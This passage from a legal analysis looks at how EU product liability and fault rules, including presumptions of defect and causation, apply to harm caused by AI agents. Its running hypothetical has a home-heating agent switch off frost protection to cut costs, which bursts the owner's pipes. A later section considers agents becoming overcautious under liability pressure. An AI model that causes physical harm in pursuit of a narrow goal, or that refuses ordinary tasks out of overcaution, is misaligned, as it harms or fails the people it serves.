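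A claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption.

National laws may also differ after they take effect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult. That wording may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than it requires.

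The old rules still apply to products that reached the market before 9 December. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules. A large enough update may turn an older agent into a new product, but courts will have to decide how large it must be.

### A burst pipe under three sets of rules

Suppose a homeowner goes away in January and asks her home agent to keep the heating bill low. On a freezing night, the agent switches off the thermostat's frost protection. The pipes burst, causing €40,000 of water damage to her home. One company trained the model, a second wrote the scaffold and sells the finished agent, and a third made the thermostat.

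The thermostat's history shows that the agent sent the command. The scaffold's instructions did not tell the agent to leave safety functions alone, but the model might have ignored such an instruction.

Under ordinary fault law, the homeowner has to prove that at least one company was careless and that its carelessness caused the damage. The scaffold maker can argue that the model would have ignored a better instruction, while the model's developer can argue that the model would have obeyed one. The thermostat maker can say that its product correctly followed a valid command. The homeowner can probably use the temperature history and a plumber's report to prove that the command led to the burst pipes. Proving why the agent sent the command would be much harder, especially in a country where courts rarely make defendants hand over internal records.

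Under the withdrawn draft, a home heating agent would probably not have been high-risk, so Article 3 would not have helped the homeowner obtain the companies' records. She would still have had to prove that the scaffold maker was careless in leaving out the instruction. If she did, the court could have presumed that the omission influenced the agent, provided it found this both reasonably likely and excessively difficult to prove.

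A neighbour whose flat was flooded might have sued the homeowner instead. The court would not have presumed that any carelessness by the homeowner caused the shutdown, because she had only switched the agent on and used it normally. It might have presumed this if she had ignored the instructions and changed the agent's safety settings.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the homeowner can sue the scaffold maker without proving carelessness if the agent reached the market on or after 9 December 2026 and the country has put the directive into national law. The scaffold maker sells the finished agent, so it is also responsible for a defect in the model, although it may be able to recover money from the model's developer later.

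Switching off frost protection on a freezing night looks like an obvious malfunction. If the homeowner proves that this caused the pipes to burst, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the scaffold maker withholds records that the court has required it to disclose. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage, because burst pipes are the kind of damage one would expect from it.

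The scaffold maker can try to rebut this, for example by proving that corrosion burst the pipes or that a power cut had already stopped the boiler. If the homeowner had ignored a clear warning, it could also argue that she was partly to blame.

The homeowner could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent unsafe. The developer has a defence if the problem came from the scaffold's design. The thermostat maker might be liable too if people are entitled to expect frost protection to stay on unless a person confirms turning it off. If several of these companies are liable, she can collect the full €40,000 from any one of them.

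| | Ordinary fault law | Withdrawn draft | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault or defect | She proves carelessness | She proves carelessness | The court can presume a defect |
| Why the agent sent the command | She proves that carelessness caused it | The court can presume that carelessness caused it | She doesn't have to trace it to one company's mistake |
| Whether the command burst the pipes | She proves it | She proves it | She proves it if she relies on an obvious malfunction |
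| Access to company records | Depends on national law | No new right, because the agent is not high-risk | Disclosure once her claim is plausible |

The new rules are clearly the best of the three for her, but they could be useless if the facts changed slightly. If the agent had turned the heating up instead of down and added €900 to her bill, her loss would be purely financial, and the directive would not cover it. Nor would it cover a café's stock if the water had destroyed it on the floor below. The withdrawn draft had neither exclusion. It would have left national law to decide which losses counted, and businesses could have used its presumption.

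### Earlier presumptions in Germany

Germany has used presumptions of causation against drug companies and factories for decades. Since 2002, a patient who claims under its Medicinal Products Act has had to show that the drug was capable of causing the injury in their particular case. The court considers the dose, the timing, the symptoms, the patient's health and other factors, and if it finds that the drug was capable of causing the injury, it presumes that the drug did. Patients also have a right to information from the manufacturer.

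But the presumption does not apply if something else was also capable of causing the injury. A drug company can defeat it by pointing to a patient's smoking or high blood pressure, for example, without proving that either caused the injury. It normally can't do so by pointing to another drug.

Germany's Environmental Liability Act, in force since 1991, works in much the same way. If a factory was capable of causing the damage, the court presumes that it did. The operator can avoid the presumption by showing that the factory was running properly and within the rules, or that something else could have caused the damage. The Act has led to few reported judgments. Factories may have become safer, or operators may have settled claims privately, but exceptions this broad would also discourage people from suing.

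An exception like this would be especially damaging in AI cases, which nearly always have another possible cause. The scaffold maker and the model developer could each blame the other's component. The Product Liability Directive has no such automatic exception, so a defendant has to persuade the court that the presumption is wrong. Following safety rules is not a general defence either. On paper, the new presumptions are therefore considerably stronger than the German ones.

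### The vaccine ruling

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem under the old product liability rules in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017). A Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccinations, and later died. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease.

The court held that a national court could still infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence. Such evidence might be that the illness began soon after vaccination, the patient had no personal or family history of it, and many similar cases had been reported. But the court did not allow a rule that these facts always prove causation. The claimant still had the burden of proof, and judges had to weigh the evidence in each case.

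Relying on timing is risky because some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence. Suppose a million people receive a harmless vaccine, and 60 of them would develop a disease in the following year anyway. About five of those 60 would fall ill within a month. If their families sued, each family could point to the timing and perhaps to the other four cases.

Circumstantial evidence is often better in a case about an AI agent than in one about a vaccine. The thermostat's history shows a command from the agent, while a vaccinated patient may have only timing and the absence of another explanation. Experts can also rerun the same agent, which they can't do with a patient.

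Another decision of the same court may be more useful for AI. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the court held that pacemakers and defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Thousands of people may use the same version of an agent. If that version had switched off frost protection in 200 other homes, the homeowner would have a strong argument that her copy was defective too.

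### Whether companies are better placed to find the cause

The argument for presumptions starts from the fact that companies usually hold the evidence. The European Commission noted that the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep records but gives injured people no right to see them. The homeowner has the thermostat's history, while the scaffold maker has the agent's instructions and probably a record of every command the agent sent.

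Companies can object that they often don't understand the system either. The scaffold maker cannot inspect a model it rents, and even the developer may not be able to explain why the model took one action rather than another. A presumption against these companies might then penalize them for ignorance that nobody could have avoided.

This is a good argument against assuming that a company is hiding something, but a weaker one for making the victim lose. The scaffold maker chose the model, decided what the agent could control and could have negotiated for access to the developer's records. The homeowner could do none of these things. If neither side can discover the cause, the court still has to decide who bears the loss, and the company can spread it across its customers.

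The argument is much weaker against a private person who deploys an agent, because that person may have no more evidence than the victim. So the withdrawn draft's protection for private users was sensible.

A company may also be able to investigate more cheaply than the claimant. Suppose it would cost the homeowner €60,000 to hire experts, reconstruct the agent and test it, while the scaffold maker could do the same for €10,000. If the homeowner has the burden of proof, neither side runs the test, because she would not spend €60,000 to recover €40,000. If the court presumes causation, the scaffold maker will run it whenever the result has a better than one in four chance of clearing the company.

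The most serious objection is that companies will pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose 100 homeowners each claim €40,000 from a careless scaffold maker whose fault caused 60 of the losses, and the court presumes causation in every case. The maker should pay €2.4 million of the €4 million claimed.

| Outcome | Damages the company pays | Difference from the harm its fault caused |
|---|---|---|
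| No presumption, and no claimant can prove the cause | €0 | €2.4 million too little |
| Presumption, and the company can't disprove any claim | €4 million | €1.6 million too much |
| Presumption, and the company disproves 30 of the 40 wrong claims | €2.8 million | €0.4 million too much |

The presumption gives a better result in both cases, but it is accurate only if the company can disprove most of the wrong claims. That may be impossible when an agent behaves partly at random. In the earlier database example, reruns could show that carelessness caused 10 of the 30 deletions, but not which ones.

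The withdrawn draft could have made the company pay far too little or far too much. A court might have decided that a one-in-three chance was not "reasonably likely", and the company would then have paid nothing. If the court had applied the presumption instead, the company could have rebutted it, according to the European Commission, by showing that its fault "could not have caused the damage". It could not have shown that when its fault had caused a third of the deletions, so it would have paid for all 30 instead of the 10 it caused. Proportional liability would be more accurate, but neither directive provides for it.

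### Whether companies would become too cautious

A company that might have to pay for three times the harm it caused could become too cautious. Its agent might ask permission before every trivial action or refuse to control heating at all. A thermostat maker might block other companies' agents, even if most customers found them useful.

Suppose each of the 30 failures costs €40,000, and a safeguard costing €600,000 would prevent 10 of them. The safeguard isn't worth buying, because it would prevent only €400,000 of harm. But the company will buy it if it must pay for all 30 failures (€1.2 million) without the safeguard and for none with it.

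Under fault law, this should not happen if courts set the standard of care correctly, because leaving out such an expensive safeguard would not be careless. The withdrawn draft would not have changed that, since claimants would still have had to prove fault. The danger is greater while companies don't know what courts will require, as is now the case with AI agents.

The Product Liability Directive may also avoid the problem if courts treat every such failure as an obvious malfunction. The company then pays for all 30 failures without the safeguard and for the remaining 20 with it. The safeguard saves the company €400,000, exactly the harm it prevents, so the company rightly doesn't buy it. The incentive would again be too strong if courts treated the missing safeguard as the defect and presumed that it had caused every failure.

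This suggests that presuming a defect from a malfunction is better than presuming that a particular mistake caused the harm. But presuming a defect only works where people can agree on what counts as a malfunction. An agent that switches off frost protection in January has clearly malfunctioned. It is harder to say whether an agent malfunctioned when it chose a cheap builder who later damaged a roof.

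### Whether the threat of losing improves records

Supporters of presumptions also expect them to make companies keep better records. Suppose a company faces ten claims a year of €40,000 each. Good logs would cost €50,000 a year and show that the company was responsible in five cases and not in the other five.

Suppose a company faces ten claims. If the claimants have the burden of proof and can't win without logs, a company that keeps none pays nothing. Keeping logs would cost it €250,000, including €200,000 in damages and €50,000 for the logs. If the court instead presumes defect and causation, the company loses all ten cases without logs and pays €400,000, so keeping logs saves it €150,000.

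A court can require a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so the disclosure rules alone do not solve the problem of a company that kept no records. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult fills much of this gap. Missing logs make proof harder for the claimant and leave the company less evidence to rebut the presumption. But the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, so a company might escape liability if its lack of records left no useful evidence.

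Disclosure on its own can make records worse. After an accident, an AI company might discourage investigators from writing down what they find, as insurers' lawyers sometimes do after cyberattacks. Presumptions reduce this temptation because the company may lose if it has no report that clears it. A specific legal duty to keep logs would be more reliable, but it wouldn't give victims access to the logs.

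Keeping more records can also harm the people they describe. A home agent's logs might reveal when somebody sleeps, travels or has visitors. A company worried about lawsuits might keep these logs for years, since the directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market. It would be better to keep detailed records of the agent's commands and delete most of what it observed about the household.

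Nobody has yet tested how these presumptions affect AI companies. The evidence from Germany mainly shows that the exceptions can matter as much as the presumption. The argument about who holds the evidence is strong for companies that sell finished agents. The argument about cheaper investigation is good where a company can reproduce a failure, but much weaker when reruns give only a probability.

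### What national courts could do without the withdrawn draft

Rimkute thinks the controversy over the withdrawal is overstated because national courts will have to reach similar results anyway. She argues that, under the EU's principle of effectiveness, national rules must not make compensation excessively difficult to obtain when a claim involves a breach of the AI Act. The Court of Justice relied on this principle in *Crehan* and *Manfredi* to protect people's right to compensation for breaches of EU competition law, although no EU statute had set out the liability rules.

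She adds that national courts already have suitable tools. French courts can infer causation when no other plausible explanation remains. For example, if a patient develops an infection after a blood transfusion and no other source is likely, the clinic must prove that the blood was clean. German courts may presume liability if a product increased the risk of the harm that occurred. Courts elsewhere can infer fault from the kind of accident, as in *res ipsa loquitur*, or assume that evidence a party withheld would have hurt its case.

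The Commission's explanation partly supports her, since the Commission said national law already had such tools. But it also warned that courts would adapt them unpredictably, leaving companies and victims with 27 different sets of rules.

Rimkute's argument is strongest when a company has clearly breached the AI Act and the victim has good circumstantial evidence, but it does not show that courts must presume causation in every such case. *Sanofi Pasteur* concerned a directive that explicitly gave injured people a right to compensation, while the AI Act contains no such general right. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether to extend the reasoning of its competition cases to the Act. The EU has also delayed a core part of the Act, as Stanciuc notes, so some of the duties these claims would depend on don't yet apply.

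Many agents would not be high-risk under the AI Act even then. If the home heating agent had added €900 to the bill, there might be no breach of the Act and no claim under the product rules. The homeowner would have to rely on her contract or on her country's ordinary fault law. A lawsuit could establish whether fault law allows a presumption that helps her, but it would not be sensible to take a case to the Court of Justice over €900.
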